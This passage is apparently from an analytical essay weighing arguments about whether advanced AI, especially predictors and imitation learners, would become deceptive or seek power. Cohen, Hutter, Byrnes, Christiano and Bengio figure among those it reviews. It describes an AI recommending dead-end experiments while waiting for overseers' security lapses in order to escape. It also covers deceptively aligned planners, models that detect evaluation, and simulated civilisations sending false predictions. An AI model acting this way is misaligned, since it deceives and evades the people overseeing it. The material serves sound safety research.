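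This defeats the bare counting argument, but it doesn't show that the weights favour honesty. Hubinger and colleagues give reasons to think they might favour simple substitutes for the intended goal. If evolution had given people the single goal of spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly reduces its chances of having children twenty years later. Just disliking pain is much easier. Training that rewards quick or compact calculation might favour similar shortcuts. But most systems that use such shortcuts would resemble the agent that only likes red things, which has no reason to deceive anyone.

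In the *Appendices*, Cotra asks more of the optimists. To reassure her, they would have to correctly and repeatedly predict how training would fail to produce the highest-scoring behaviour, for example, that a model rewarded for approaching red objects would approach purple ones instead. This is a reasonable demand if deception earns a higher score than honesty, as it can with human raters. If both earn the same score, the score doesn't favour deception, and the optimists need only show that training finds honest systems more easily.

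Bengio and colleagues' case for a safe oracle also relies partly on a counting argument, that few of the possible predictors are dangerous. A reader who rejects the counting argument for deception should be equally wary of this one, unless there is good evidence about how likely training is to produce each kind of predictor.

### Power and the ability to take it

The premise about power assumes a learned goal and rests on instrumental convergence, which is weakest for goals an agent can easily finish. Barnett and Gillen accept that an AI might want nothing more after solving one problem, but they doubt that developers could arrange this, because they expect a trained system's goal to have many parts. If even one part is open-ended, completing the others won't satisfy the system. They also think a system able to cure cancer would need at least somewhat ambitious goals.

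A goal with many parts could also include concern for people, which might outweigh whatever the open-ended part would gain from more power. Barnett and Gillen reply that a nearly right goal can still go badly wrong if it leaves out something important. A powerful system looks for extreme outcomes, where the omission matters most. This is Goodhart's law again, and the problem depends on how hard the system pushes towards the extreme.

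Cotra assumes that Alex could defeat humanity if it were inclined to. Barnett and Gillen argue for this premise. A research project lasting years would give an AI time to learn how its overseers work and where their security is weak. If it couldn't escape, it could recommend experiments that lead nowhere while it waited for someone to make a mistake. They expect escape to be incredibly difficult, but not clearly harder than the research people would want the AI to do. They concede that close monitoring makes escape much harder without slowing research nearly as much. The premise therefore depends partly on how careful developers will be.

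### Why language models seem mild

Critics of the dangerous-by-default argument can point to the language models people use every day, which mostly seem helpful. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, finds it implausible that the models' niceness is merely a front for scheming, but he still expects future AI to be ruthless. He attributes the difference to where a system's competence comes from.

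A language model that learns which word came next in recorded text becomes more likely to write that word itself. By contrast, a person who sees a man queue for ice cream learns that the queue leads to ice cream, but has no reason to join it unless they want ice cream or want to fit in. A model that copies human text picks up human kindness along with human skill. Byrnes thinks the model's kindness is mostly stable, because people who write kindly are seldom planning to betray anyone.

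Later training can change this. Byrnes divides a model's behaviour after its first stage of training into kindness that lasts, kindness that would turn to treachery given the opportunity, and behaviour that is incoherent or bad-tempered. Training on people's ratings removes most of the third kind but doesn't distinguish between the first two, so their ratio stays about the same. Training on problems with checkable answers rewards success however the model achieves it, and Byrnes expects this to increase the treacherous share. His account is a sketch without measurements, though he cites users' reports that newer models lie and cheat more.

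Byrnes attributes 99 per cent of a current model's competence to imitation and supports the figure with partly invented numbers for a model's chance of writing a difficult proof. An untrained model has a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance. Learning from text raises this to 0.1 per cent, training on ratings to 1 per cent, and training on checkable problems to 30 per cent. Learning from text therefore accounts for 47 of the 49.5 powers of ten gained, or about 95 per cent. But the later training turns a model that nearly always fails into one that succeeds almost a third of the time, so it could matter a great deal for safety even though its share of the gain is small.

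In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that AI development will take one of two paths. If language models keep relying on imitation, they will never get far beyond what people already know, and someone will eventually build a different kind of AI that can. If developers instead make language models choose actions for their results, the models' mildness will fade. He calls methods that make models choose this way "ruthless-ifiers" because they turn a harmless rule, such as "it's bad to lie", into a dangerous one, such as "it's bad to get caught lying".

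A commenter objected that people also choose actions for their results, yet they invented writing and science without becoming ruthless, so a good enough imitation of people might do the same. Byrnes answered by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years. To make scientific progress, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that they would have to select ideas by their results, and that over the centuries this would dilute whatever they had learned from people. The objection still holds if the models could also imitate how people decide which ideas to keep, along with the social instincts that restrain people.

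The Riemann proof, nine months later, is some evidence against the claim that language models can't get far beyond human knowledge, although 41 days with a mathematician is very different from centuries in a box. By Byrnes's reasoning, the proof makes the second path more likely, along with a gradual loss of mildness as developers rely more on training for results.

### If the objective is only prediction

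Training a system only on recorded text only slightly weakens the premise about general ability, since Cotra's case for it begins with prediction. It weakens the premise about steering much more, because the system's outputs can't change that text. The system might still search internally for the best prediction, but it would not need to steer towards anything else.

We still can't tell from the loss what happens inside the system, but it could now be one of many predictors with no goal. The counting argument leaves these out because it compares only honest and deceptive goals. If a predictor did have a goal, the most likely one might be to predict the current word well, and gaining power later wouldn't help with that. The premise about the ability to take power changes less, because people might give even a pure predictor a lot of influence by following its advice.

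Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a system trained to predict what a person would do is unlikely to take control of humanity and allow its extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would allow human extinction if they had it. A system that did both would be imitating people very poorly, and an advanced one should imitate them well. A takeover is still possible, because a system can imitate people well in training and badly in an unfamiliar situation.

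Deceptive alignment is the obvious way for that to happen. The original examples involve agents trained on rewards, so Cohen and Hutter construct a version for an imitation learner. In their version, the network contains a planner with its own goal. During training, the planner makes sure the network imitates people accurately, planning to take control after release. They give two reasons why training is unlikely to produce such a planner.

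Training would favour the planner only for helping with the current prediction. For that, it needs to know how its choices affect one short calculation, but not that it runs on a computer on Earth or that the computer will still be there after training next adjusts the network. Without those beliefs, it would have no reason to protect its future operation. Hubinger and colleagues describe how a system might acquire them anyway. An AI that forecasts technology shares, for example, might receive data about current AI and learn about its own situation. But it could use that knowledge only to make better forecasts.

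The other reason is that the planner would have nothing useful to do. The network must contain a part that predicts what a person would write, and during training the planner would only have to approve that part's output, which Cohen and Hutter say a rock could do. Training would tend to repurpose the planner's parameters for something more useful, such as spotting unusual cases. The planner couldn't stop this, because its only alternative would be to withhold approval, which would make the predictions worse and lead to more changes.

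Cohen and Hutter don't consider this argument conclusive. It is strongest if the planner is separate from the part that imitates people. If the same machinery did both, training couldn't remove the planner without making the predictions worse. The argument also depends on training continuing to adjust the planner's parameters, whereas Hubinger and colleagues expect a deceptive system's goal to stay largely fixed once its outputs are good enough. Finally, the argument applies only to imitation learners. Cohen and Hutter think some other kinds of AI are dangerous, and developers who later reward a predictor for its results can no longer rely on the reasons for thinking it safe.

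## Whether accurate prediction needs a planner inside

Deceptive alignment requires a planner, a part of the system that compares possible actions by their expected results and picks the best. Training on recorded text doesn't explicitly require one, but some researchers think very accurate prediction would produce a planner anyway, either to manage the work of predicting or to simulate people who make plans.

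### Answering and optimising

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky responded to a proposal he had often heard, to build a superintelligence that has no goals and only answers questions. He argued that it would need goals to decide how to think, because it would have to plan what to learn, pick one answer from all the possible ones, and improve its own code. A computer with random contents in its memory would do none of this, so something has to steer the system towards a very small target.

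Yudkowsky thought people overlook this steering because answering a question feels effortless. Someone who says "7:30" when a stranger asks the time has already bought a watch and learned, as a child, how to look at things. They also want to answer, but don't notice that they do.

Yudkowsky concluded that a powerful optimiser is dangerous even if its only goal is to answer questions, because it might fill the universe with tiny users asking tiny, easy questions. He also doubted that programmers could prevent this by assigning an infinite penalty to every effect on the world except the answers. A spinning hard drive exerts a slight gravitational pull on objects outside the computer, so every option would incur the penalty and the AI would have no basis for choosing. He claimed only that an oracle that behaves as people imagine would be very hard to build, not that nobody could build one.

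The watch is highly optimised, as Yudkowsky says, but its makers did the optimising, and the watch doesn't compare ways of telling the time. Training could likewise do all the optimising and leave behind a network that only computes probabilities, which is a weakness in the argument. His point about deciding how to think is harder to dismiss, because a system with limited computing power can't run every calculation that might help.

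### What no human has done

In a November 2025 paper in *AI Magazine*, Cohen and Hutter reject this and five other arguments that an advanced imitation learner would threaten humanity. They argue that a takeover ending in human extinction would be a very poor imitation of people, which training discourages. They therefore expect anyone who predicts such a takeover to justify every step.

A low average loss isn't enough to make an imitator safe. Suppose a model gives a one in a million chance, at every word, to something no person would write. This raises its average loss by only about 0.000001, but over a billion words the model would write about a thousand such things. A single mistake can also change what happens afterwards. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) addresses this problem with an imitator that asks the person for help when it is unsure. If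 an event would be unlikely with the person acting throughout, this method can limit how likely it becomes when the imitator acts instead.

A takeover would need a long series of well-chosen outputs, which scattered mistakes wouldn't produce. Critics therefore look for something that could coordinate the outputs. Cohen and Hutter discuss deceptive alignment, hostile hypotheses inside an ideal predictor, and four arguments that start from more ordinary features of prediction.

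### Choosing what to compute

One argument develops a point Yudkowsky made in 2008. Suppose an oracle has one minute to estimate whether a bank will fail. It could examine the bank's loans, study past failures or model how depositors will react, but it doesn't have time for all three. A good predictor would learn to choose the calculation most likely to make its answer accurate, and the part that chooses is already a planner. If more computing power would improve the answer, the planner has a reason to acquire more, even to the point of taking over every computer on Earth.

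Cohen and Hutter first point out that the planner's goal is short-term. The answer is due in a minute, and nothing that happens later can improve it. But their main reply concerns what the planner would believe about its own actions. To choose between calculations, it needs a model of what each one would lead to. They compare two such models:

- In Model N, the planner's choice affects which calculation runs, and through it the accuracy of the prediction. The model includes no effects of the choice after that.
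- In Model M, the planner's choice changes the state of a particular computer on Earth. This produces the prediction, but it can also affect other machines and people.

Only Model M includes a way to seize a data centre. But the two models fit the planner's experience equally well, because the planner has only ever seen its choices run calculations that led to predictions of varying accuracy. Model M is more complicated, so a learner that prefers simple explanations would use Model N. A planner using Model N wouldn't need to be restrained from taking over the Earth, because it wouldn't understand its actions as affecting the Earth.

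Such a planner would still need a great deal of information about the Earth, since it directs calculations about what people will do. Model N leaves out only the effects of the planner's own choices on the world outside the calculation.

One way to make the preference for simplicity exact is to halve an explanation's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. If Model M takes 100 more bits to describe than the other model, the planner would give it about one chance in 10³⁰. Experience wouldn't change these odds as long as both models fitted it equally well. A large reward couldn't make up for them either, because the planner can gain at most one perfect prediction.

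Real calculations have physical side effects, and an unusual calculation might make the hardware misbehave in a way that affected other equipment. Cohen and Hutter reply that engineers work hard to prevent this, so the planner is very unlikely to have seen it happen by accident. Until the planner had seen such an effect, it would have no reason to look for one.

In terms of the four conditions, this planner chooses actions only for their effects inside the calculation, as a chess program picks moves only to reach checkmate. The actions it considers also don't include getting more computers.

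Bengio and colleagues propose an oracle that would make some of these choices visible. A component called the Explainer generates statements that might help answer a question, such as the steps of a proof, and the predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true. People could then read the statements the system had evaluated. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network's parameters could still contain a hidden planner whose work is never put into words.

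### A planner that has read about itself

Language models learn from text about data centres, training and other language models. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that models can detect when someone is evaluating them, and possibly when someone is training them. Such a system might seem to have Model M already, because its knowledge of the Earth includes the computer it runs on.

Cohen and Hutter anticipate this objection and give two answers. The first is that a description of the Earth includes only what the planner actually does, while a planner has to consider what would happen if it did something else. If it is going to examine the bank's loans, even a complete history of the world would record only that calculation and its effects. To learn what would happen if it modelled the depositors instead, the planner would have to imagine different activity in the right computer chips and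 work out the consequences.

Their other answer is that no description of the world, however detailed, determines where the planner's choices enter it. A flight simulator could contain every aircraft in the sky, but a programmer would still have to connect the joystick to one of them. A planner that knew everything about a data centre in Iowa would still need a rule connecting its options to the chips there, and this rule makes Model M more complicated.

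These answers show that the connection takes extra bits, but not that it takes many. Developers often tell a model its name and which company made it, and it might need little more to identify the right computer. If the connection took only 10 extra bits, the planner would give Model M about one chance in a thousand, which might be too high to ignore. Cohen and Hutter's case would then depend more on the planner's short-term goal, because even a planner that was certain it was running in Iowa couldn't take over the world in time to improve a prediction due in one second.

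Learning from acting would make a bigger difference than learning from reading. Suppose developers train a system to use a computer, where it writes a command, a file changes, and it reads the new file before deciding what to do next. Model N can't explain why the file changed, so a planner that accounts for its effects on the outside world will do better. Cohen and Hutter's argument holds only if the planner has never seen its choices affect anything outside the calculation while the calculation is still running. This is true of a predictor trained only on recorded text, but not of an assistant trained to carry out tasks.

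### Simulating people who plan

A predictor might also contain a planner because the people it predicts make plans. Yudkowsky argued on Twitter in January 2023 that a system able to simulate a person doing mathematics must contain the ability to do mathematics, and that the same is true of working out how to achieve a goal. For example, a system that accurately predicts a chess grandmaster's moves must be able to find good moves. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the argument, the part that can plan would then discover that gaining control over people is the best way to achieve its goals.

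One answer is that people usually plan fairly well but a little lazily, so a system can predict an office memo without simulating a planner that would use every resource in the universe.

Cohen and Hutter also distinguish making a plan from carrying it out. A planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and an account of what those actions do. Suppose a predictor simulates a manager who wants to manufacture computers and has a keyboard. The routine might produce a list of keystrokes that would send emails and make payments if typed. But the predictor only holds these keystrokes as numbers in memory and uses them to estimate what the manager would type, so it sends no emails.

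The planning routine could affect the world directly if the actions it chose between were writing different numbers into the computer's memory. But a human manager doesn't plan in those terms, so imitating one doesn't require the predictor to run the routine on that problem.

This distinction no longer protects people if someone connects the predictor to a real email account, because the emails it writes on the manager's behalf will be sent and someone may build the computers. But the system would still be imitating the manager, who presumably wouldn't exterminate humanity to meet a production target. It would be about as dangerous as a person with the same goals and abilities, so it could still do harm if it were imitating a swindler.

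The simulated planner could also differ from the person. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger argued that a system trained to imitate human decisions should learn something close to the way people plan, but shouldn't be expected to learn it exactly. Cohen and Hutter go further, arguing that a learner that prefers simple explanations might learn to plan perfectly, because achieving a goal in the best possible way is often a simpler idea than achieving it as a human would. The perfect plan might involve taking over the world.

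Cohen and Hutter reply that people are easy to distinguish from perfect planners. Suppose travellers book the first acceptable train 90 per cent of the time and compare every fare the other 10 per cent. A model that predicts nearly perfect planning, with only a 1 per cent chance of booking the first acceptable train, would have an average penalty of 4.15, compared with 0.33 for a model with the right percentages. Training would therefore strongly favour the accurate model.

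A model could avoid most of the penalty by imitating people in most situations and planning perfectly only where all the recorded decisions were the best ones. But Cohen and Hutter point out that this would be a complicated explanation of the whole dataset, so a preference for simplicity would make it less likely.

Krueger's original version is harder to answer. In his example, a person plans only a limited time ahead, and an AI learns to plan the same way but without the limit. Suppose the person never looks more than 40 years ahead, but every recorded decision concerns the next few weeks. Planning with or without the limit might then lead to the same decisions, and so to the same loss. Planning without the limit is simpler, and the difference might appear only when the AI had a chance to carry out a plan lasting centuries.

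Cohen and Hutter note that no human has ever taken over the world just to make sure of achieving a goal. But a planner without the time limit might not have tried either in the recorded situations, if it had no realistic way of succeeding. Krueger was unsure how much the problem mattered, and suggested that such mistakes might be fairly harmless or that engineers could choose models less likely to plan. An AI that looked too far ahead might also have learned the person's concern for others, which would still restrain it.

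### Continuing a story about an AI

A predictor could carry out a dangerous plan without having a goal of its own. Cohen and Hutter draw this argument from a 2022 story by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which a language model treats its recent outputs as the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI and continues that story. The AI in such stories often takes over, so the model tries to take over too. The better the model is at predicting stories, the more closely it follows the plot. Branwen considered this plausible but not likely.

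Cohen and Hutter answer that the model would normally have a better explanation for the text, that people on Earth wrote it. They accept that someone could set up such a story deliberately, as the creator of the program ChaosGPT did by telling a language model to destroy humanity. But the model would then be imitating a human author, and human authors don't know how to take over the world. If a novelist wrote commands for a villainous AI and someone ran them on a real computer, the world would survive.

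The reply about who wrote the text is weaker for a modern assistant, because an AI did write its recent outputs and its instructions often describe it as an AI. To predict what an AI would write next, the assistant might draw on everything people have written about AI, including a lot of fiction.

The reply about human authors is more convincing, but it rules out only a takeover, since a thriller writer may know enough about fraud or computer security for a villain's methods to work. The reply also holds only if a model imitating an author can't come up with a better plan than the author could.

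### Beyond human ability

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose someone multiplies the prime numbers 101 and 113 and writes down the result, 11,413, followed by the two primes. The writer only had to multiply, but a predictor that has seen only 11,413 has to factor it, which becomes far harder as the primes get longer. Similarly, a scientist can report the result of an experiment after running it, but a predictor has to work out the result without running it.

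Some readers thought Yudkowsky concluded too much from this. It shows that training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability, but so does training it to play chess or calculate digits of pi. It doesn't show how much any particular model will improve or that the model will think differently from a person.

A more capable predictor also doesn't necessarily produce superhuman output. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess their mistakes. She may be much cleverer than the person she plays, but she has to include those mistakes to play them well. A superhuman predictor continuing a novelist's story would write what the novelist would have written, so Cohen and Hutter's simple argument would still apply.

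The list of primes, by contrast, looks like one a person could have written, but a predictor that completes it correctly may have solved a problem no person could solve. The same could happen whenever a text gives a result that its writer learned more easily than the predictor could. For example, a predictor continuing a 2040 news report about a new cure would have to work out what the cure was.

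*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes using predictors to get results of this kind. It argues that a model that imitates particular people shouldn't be expected to exceed their abilities, but that a predictor could produce text nobody in its training data would write if it predicted people who might exist in other circumstances. The text would still be limited to what some conceivable human could produce.

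An imitator can also become more capable than a person in less exotic ways. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers train models on nearly all written text, so a model could combine more knowledge than any one person has. It could also use fast search programs, write new tools and make many copies of itself. Even if each copy thought like an ordinary person, together they could be far more powerful than any person has ever been.

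### What people would do with more power

If imitators could become that powerful, their safety would depend on what people would do in their position. One reader of Cohen and Hutter's online manuscript objected that nobody has ever controlled humanity because nobody has been able to. History therefore provides no data on how many people would refuse the chance. The reader agreed that imitation learners are probably safe, but mainly because they are unlikely to become that powerful.

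Another reader replied that people care less about extra money as they get richer, so someone who received ten million dollars would probably invest it safely rather than risk it for a chance at ten trillion. The critic answered that many people would still take ten trillion dollars without others' consent if they could get away with it, and said it would be surprising if fewer than 10 per cent would.

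The objection weakens the claim about control more than the claim about extinction. Many people want power, but very few want everyone they know to die. Suppose 10 per cent of people would take total control if they could, and one in a thousand of those would then allow humanity to die out, so that one person in 10,000 would do both. That chance is fairly small for a single imitator, but if people ran a million independent imitators with that much power, about a hundred would be willing to do both.

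This example assumes that each of the imitators could gain total control, but they couldn't all do so at once, and those that opposed a takeover might stop the others. But Cohen and Hutter's argument concerns extinction, so it offers much less reassurance about a system that would keep people alive under a permanent dictatorship.

### Systems that keep learning

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that developers have also trained the leading language models on rewards, so the conclusion about imitation learners doesn't cover them. Even without those rewards, a system might not remain a pure imitator if it kept learning after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* that developers normally keep training separate from use, so any further learning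 goes into a later version.

Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that a model with fixed parameters can't imitate the way people master a new subject over weeks or months. He imagines training a model on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read. A student could gradually come to understand the books because learning changes the student's brain. But the model's parameters wouldn't change, and it has only a fixed number of processing steps to produce each word.

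Many ideas in linear algebra build on earlier ones, so Byrnes thinks the model would run out of steps before it understood the later ones. Writing notes wouldn't help much, because the model would have to interpret them from scratch for each new word. He predicts it would fail to answer difficult questions that go beyond the textbooks, but nobody has run the experiment.

A commenter replied that the model might learn to write explanations that it could process in its first few steps. Each new idea would then take fewer steps to use, leaving more for the next one. The commenter wasn't sure prediction alone would teach a model to do this, but thought training on rewards might. In that case, the model might not need to change its parameters during use, but it would no longer have learned only by imitation.

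If Byrnes is right, developers who want an AI to master new subjects will have to let its parameters change as it works. Its safety would depend on what that further training rewards. One critic of relying on imitation gives the example of a program that learns Pac-Man by imitating people who are kind to the ghosts. If the program then keeps learning from the game's score, it will soon stop playing that way.

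Developers might avoid this problem by training the system only to imitate people more faithfully over longer periods, including how they learn. But if the system learned from its own use, that could undermine Cohen and Hutter's argument about planners, even if its only objective remained prediction. Its training text would include people's reactions to its answers, so its answer to one question could affect how easy later text was to predict. Model N leaves out that effect, and a planner that accounted for it might make better predictions.

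## What unlimited compute does to a predictor

In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a text predictor with almost unlimited training data and computing power. He started from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from that year that made mistakes when counting past five. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Alexander expected a similar program with a thousand times more data and compute to learn addition, because it would find the pattern in sentences containing the word "plus". He then imagined prompting a near-infinite version with "P != NP". This model would have learned to predict the next step of any proof, so it would keep predicting steps until it had written a full proof.

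The prompt is P ≠ NP, a conjecture about hard searches. Suppose someone at Meta wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group takes only 44,850 comparisons, but nobody knows a much faster way to find such a group than trying them all. If P ≠ NP, no fast method exists for this problem or for thousands of equivalent ones. The conjecture was still open on 3 December 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) called it the biggest open problem in mathematics and said not to expect AI to settle it soon.

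Alexander's predictor doesn't need a goal, because it only continues the text. It might not even produce a proof, since most pages that contain "P != NP" go on to say that nobody has proved it. Someone who wanted a proof would have to write a prompt that looked like the opening of a paper containing one. If this is all that happens, unlimited compute makes an oracle much more capable but no more dangerous. The main counterargument concerns the strange explanations of its data that such a predictor would have enough compute to consider.

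### The ideal predictor

Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, is the standard model of prediction with unlimited compute. It runs every possible computer program, discards those whose output doesn't match the data so far, and averages the predictions of the rest. Shorter programs count for more:

weight of a program = 2^(−length in bits)

chance that a symbol comes next = weight of matching programs that print it next / weight of all matching programs that print anything next

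A program that is 20 bits shorter than another therefore starts with 2²⁰, or about a million, times the weight.

Suppose the data so far are 0101 and only two programs match: a 10-bit program that repeats "01" forever, and a 13-bit program that prints 0101 followed by endless 1s. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 8/9. If the next symbol is 0, the predictor discards the longer program.

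No real computer can do this exactly, because no general method can tell whether a program that has stopped printing will ever print another symbol. A program's length also depends on the programming language, so there are many versions of the ideal predictor, each giving more weight to different programs.

The predictor is still very accurate. If some program of L bits gives the right probabilities for the data, the predictor's total penalty over the whole future exceeds that program's by at most L × ln 2. For a program of 1,000 bits, the limit is about 693, which is negligible when spread over billions of predictions.

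But the limit applies only to the total penalty and doesn't restrict when the errors happen. Giving a 50 per cent chance to something that was certain adds 0.69 to the penalty, whether the question was about the next word of an advertisement or the safety of a reactor. A thousand such errors would fit within the limit, and they could all be on the questions that matter most.

### Intelligent life inside a program

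In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that something might deliberately place the errors there. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out the argument, which starts from the fact that some of the programs describe whole universes:

1. A very short program can compute a universe. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule, takes only a few bytes to write. The post guesses that about 16 bytes could cover the rule, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction about which cell to print as output. A more cautious range is 10 to 1,000 bytes.
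2. Intelligent inhabitants appear in some of these universes. They gather resources for the usual instrumental reasons and come to control more and more of their universe.
3. They discover that their physics is simple, and realise that anyone using Solomonoff induction elsewhere is giving weight to the program that computes them.
4. They work out which parts of their universe a short program would probably read as output, and which important decisions elsewhere depend on such a predictor.
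5. They arrange those parts to match the data that the predictor's users have already seen, so the program stays in the running.
6. When an important decision comes up, they send a false prediction that serves their own aims. If the users had asked what software to run next, for example, the answer might be software that the inhabitants designed.

The predictor itself meets none of the four conditions from the Riemann story, because it only adds up weights. The inhabitants of one of its hypotheses might meet all four, and they would influence the world through people who trusted the predictor. Instrumental convergence would then make an oracle dangerous even though its own objective doesn't refer to the world.

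This would matter only if such programs outweighed the honest ones. They might, because the honest ones may be long. Suppose the task is to predict what a certain person will type. A program could simulate the person's room, the Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. The universe may take the fewest bits to describe, because its starting conditions are simpler than those of a room with a person in it. But the program must then pick out one keyboard in all of space and time, which could take many bits. A program that simulates a simpler universe, whose inhabitants have found the keyboard for their own reasons, might be shorter.

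*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* makes this less strange by describing an invented version of Python in which the programmer has to type every letter of a command ten times. The shortest way to write almost any long program in it is to call the command that runs ordinary Python and write the rest in that. If the invented version had a safety feature that ordinary Python lacked, nearly all of these shortest programs would bypass it.

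The inhabitants could also concentrate on users whose version of the predictor happened to favour their universe, which by the post's guess might be one universe in a million to one in a billion, and on perhaps one in a thousand of those users' decisions. Ignoring everything else would multiply their influence on the remaining cases by between a billion and a trillion, equivalent to 30 to 40 bits of program length.

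A program that predicts well and then turns treacherous need not be longer than one that just predicts well, because it contains only simple physics and the treachery is the inhabitants' own plan. Civilisations with conflicting aims also might not cancel each other out. One simple universe might have most of the weight, or a hundred rival civilisations might each act with a 1 per cent chance and otherwise let the others act.

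A more serious problem is that the inhabitants would have to simulate other universes in great detail to learn who uses the predictor and for what, when they could use the same computers for things they value at home. As in Thorstad's bank example, they may have a reason to seek this power but not find it worth the effort.

### Whether the indirect explanation is shorter

Cohen and Hutter answer that the inhabitants are an unnecessary step. They compare three explanations for a set of data about human behaviour.

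| Explanation of the data | What the program has to describe |
|---|---|
| The data come from Earth | How Earth works, and where on Earth the data come from |
| The data come from an important world that someone could exploit | What makes a world important and exploitable, which of those worlds is Earth, and where on Earth the data come from |
| Intelligent beings are copying data from such a world | A universe whose inhabitants decide to copy data from important, exploitable worlds, which of those worlds is Earth, and where on Earth the data come from |

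A program could directly use whatever method the beings use to choose a world. Cohen and Hutter think this would be much simpler than describing beings who might adopt the method, and the program would contain nobody who could betray the user. They also think Christiano was wrong to treat the added complexity of locating the data as an opportunity for the beings. The beings have to locate the same keyboard, so every row includes that complexity. If the last explanation were the simplest, people should believe it about their own lives, as in Descartes's worry that a demon was feeding him all his experiences.

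In an online debate with Christiano in 2021, Cohen argued that the inhabitants couldn't control an output they never see, because they couldn't know whether a given signal came out as a 1 or a 0. Christiano replied that they wouldn't need to know. If a program read their signals the wrong way round, its output would fail to match the data from the start, and the predictor would discard it. The remaining programs would read the signals as intended, so the final, false symbol would come out as intended too. The inhabitants could also send the same message in many ways at once. A camera on Earth is very hard for a short program to find, but a civilisation that wanted to be found could build something conspicuous, such as a pattern of star-sized clumps of matter.

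Cohen eventually gave rough estimates of 96 bits for the route through the inhabitants and 30 bits for the direct route. The 96 bits included 18 for a universe that produces the inhabitants and 40 for guessing how a program would read their output. After Christiano questioned the 40, Cohen lowered it to 25. The remaining gap of 51 bits would give the direct route about two million billion times as much weight.

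Christiano disputed both sides of Cohen's calculation. Cohen's count included twenty bits which implied that only one civilisation in a million would try to influence a predictor, and Christiano found that surprisingly low. He also thought Cohen was comparing the wrong programs. If one program can search possible worlds for important decisions, another can search them for whatever signal is easiest to recognise, and Christiano expected the second search to be simpler to describe. The inhabitants of those worlds would then only have to produce that signal.

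Both of them were guessing the lengths of programs that nobody has written, and an error of 20 bits changes the odds a millionfold. Cohen's estimate for one item ranged from 18 to 150 bits. Christiano's argument remains a real possibility for the ideal predictor, but the debate doesn't provide a good way to estimate how likely it is.

### When compute is finite

The ideal predictor ignores how long a program takes to run, which is why whole universes can count as simple explanations. A modified version, known as a speed prior, also penalises slowness:

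weight of a program = 2^(−length in bits) / number of steps it runs

A program that simulates a universe for 10³⁰ steps before anyone in it can send a signal incurs a penalty equivalent to about 100 bits, compared with 40 for one that predicts the same data through shortcuts in 10¹² steps. This favours the shortcut by 60 bits, more than the gap in Cohen's estimate. The penalty also applies to an honest simulation of our own universe, but a good predictor doesn't need one.

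Any finite limit on the predictor's compute creates a further difficulty for the inhabitants. They have to work out what the predictor's users will do, but they have less computing power than the predictor because they exist only inside one of the programs it is running. They might manage with a rough understanding of the users, though it would have to be rougher if the predictor had less compute.

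Penalising slow programs may not remove the danger completely. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* reports an argument by Evan Hubinger that a fast program can contain wasteful ones. Suppose the quickest way to solve a problem is to search for a neural network that solves it. Finding the fastest such network could take more time than it saves, so the fastest program overall might use a slower one. That network could spend the extra time pursuing some other aim.

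A reviewer of the post goes further and argues that nothing needs to simulate the inhabitants. The reviewer imagines a brilliant being who wakes up with no memories, surrounded by wizards who say they have summoned it to save their world. It wants to help whoever summoned it. Then it asks why it is itself, rather than one of the wizards or a milkmaid, and concludes that the best explanation is that it is in a simulation run by a distant civilisation. It decides that this civilisation is its true summoner and sets out to serve it instead of the wizards.

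The reviewer considers a system at risk if it prefers simple explanations, frames its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and can reason well enough to estimate what distant civilisations would want. A speed penalty doesn't rule this out, because the system only has to reason about such civilisations in general terms, and more compute would make it better at that. Another reader found the story alien to human thought and doubted that anyone should be more than 95 per cent confident in an argument of this kind. The reader added that no such argument would persuade a normal person to stab a relative. The reviewer replied that one might, if the person became sure that the stabbing was the only way to get both of them into heaven.

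Neural networks resemble the ideal predictor only loosely. Training favours some explanations over others, probably partly because they are simpler, but it adjusts one network a little at a time rather than comparing a list of complete programs. A network also does a fixed amount of calculation for each word, far too little to simulate a universe. An intelligent civilisation couldn't simply appear in its parameters, because the early stages of simulating one wouldn't improve the next prediction.

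The reviewer's version is easier to imagine in a network, particularly one that writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. But the network would still have to apply the conclusion to its own situation and change a prediction because of it, which would usually raise the loss on recorded text. Christiano has applied roughly the same argument to the assumptions built into neural networks. According to Cohen and Hutter, he considers it possible, rather than likely, that the argument is correct for the advanced AI people will actually build.

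### A predictor meant to become safer

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues claim that their proposed predictor, the Scientist AI, would become safer and more accurate with more compute, whereas they fear current systems will become more deceptive. One part of the Scientist AI generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to give the probability that a statement is true.

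The system is supposed to keep every theory that fits the evidence, weighted by how plausible it is, instead of choosing one. Suppose two equally plausible theories fit all the evidence about a new drug, and the drug cures people under the first theory but kills them under the second. A system that chose the first theory would confidently recommend the drug, while one that averaged the two theories' predictions would report a 50 per cent chance of death. A doctor who saw that figure would know to run more tests.

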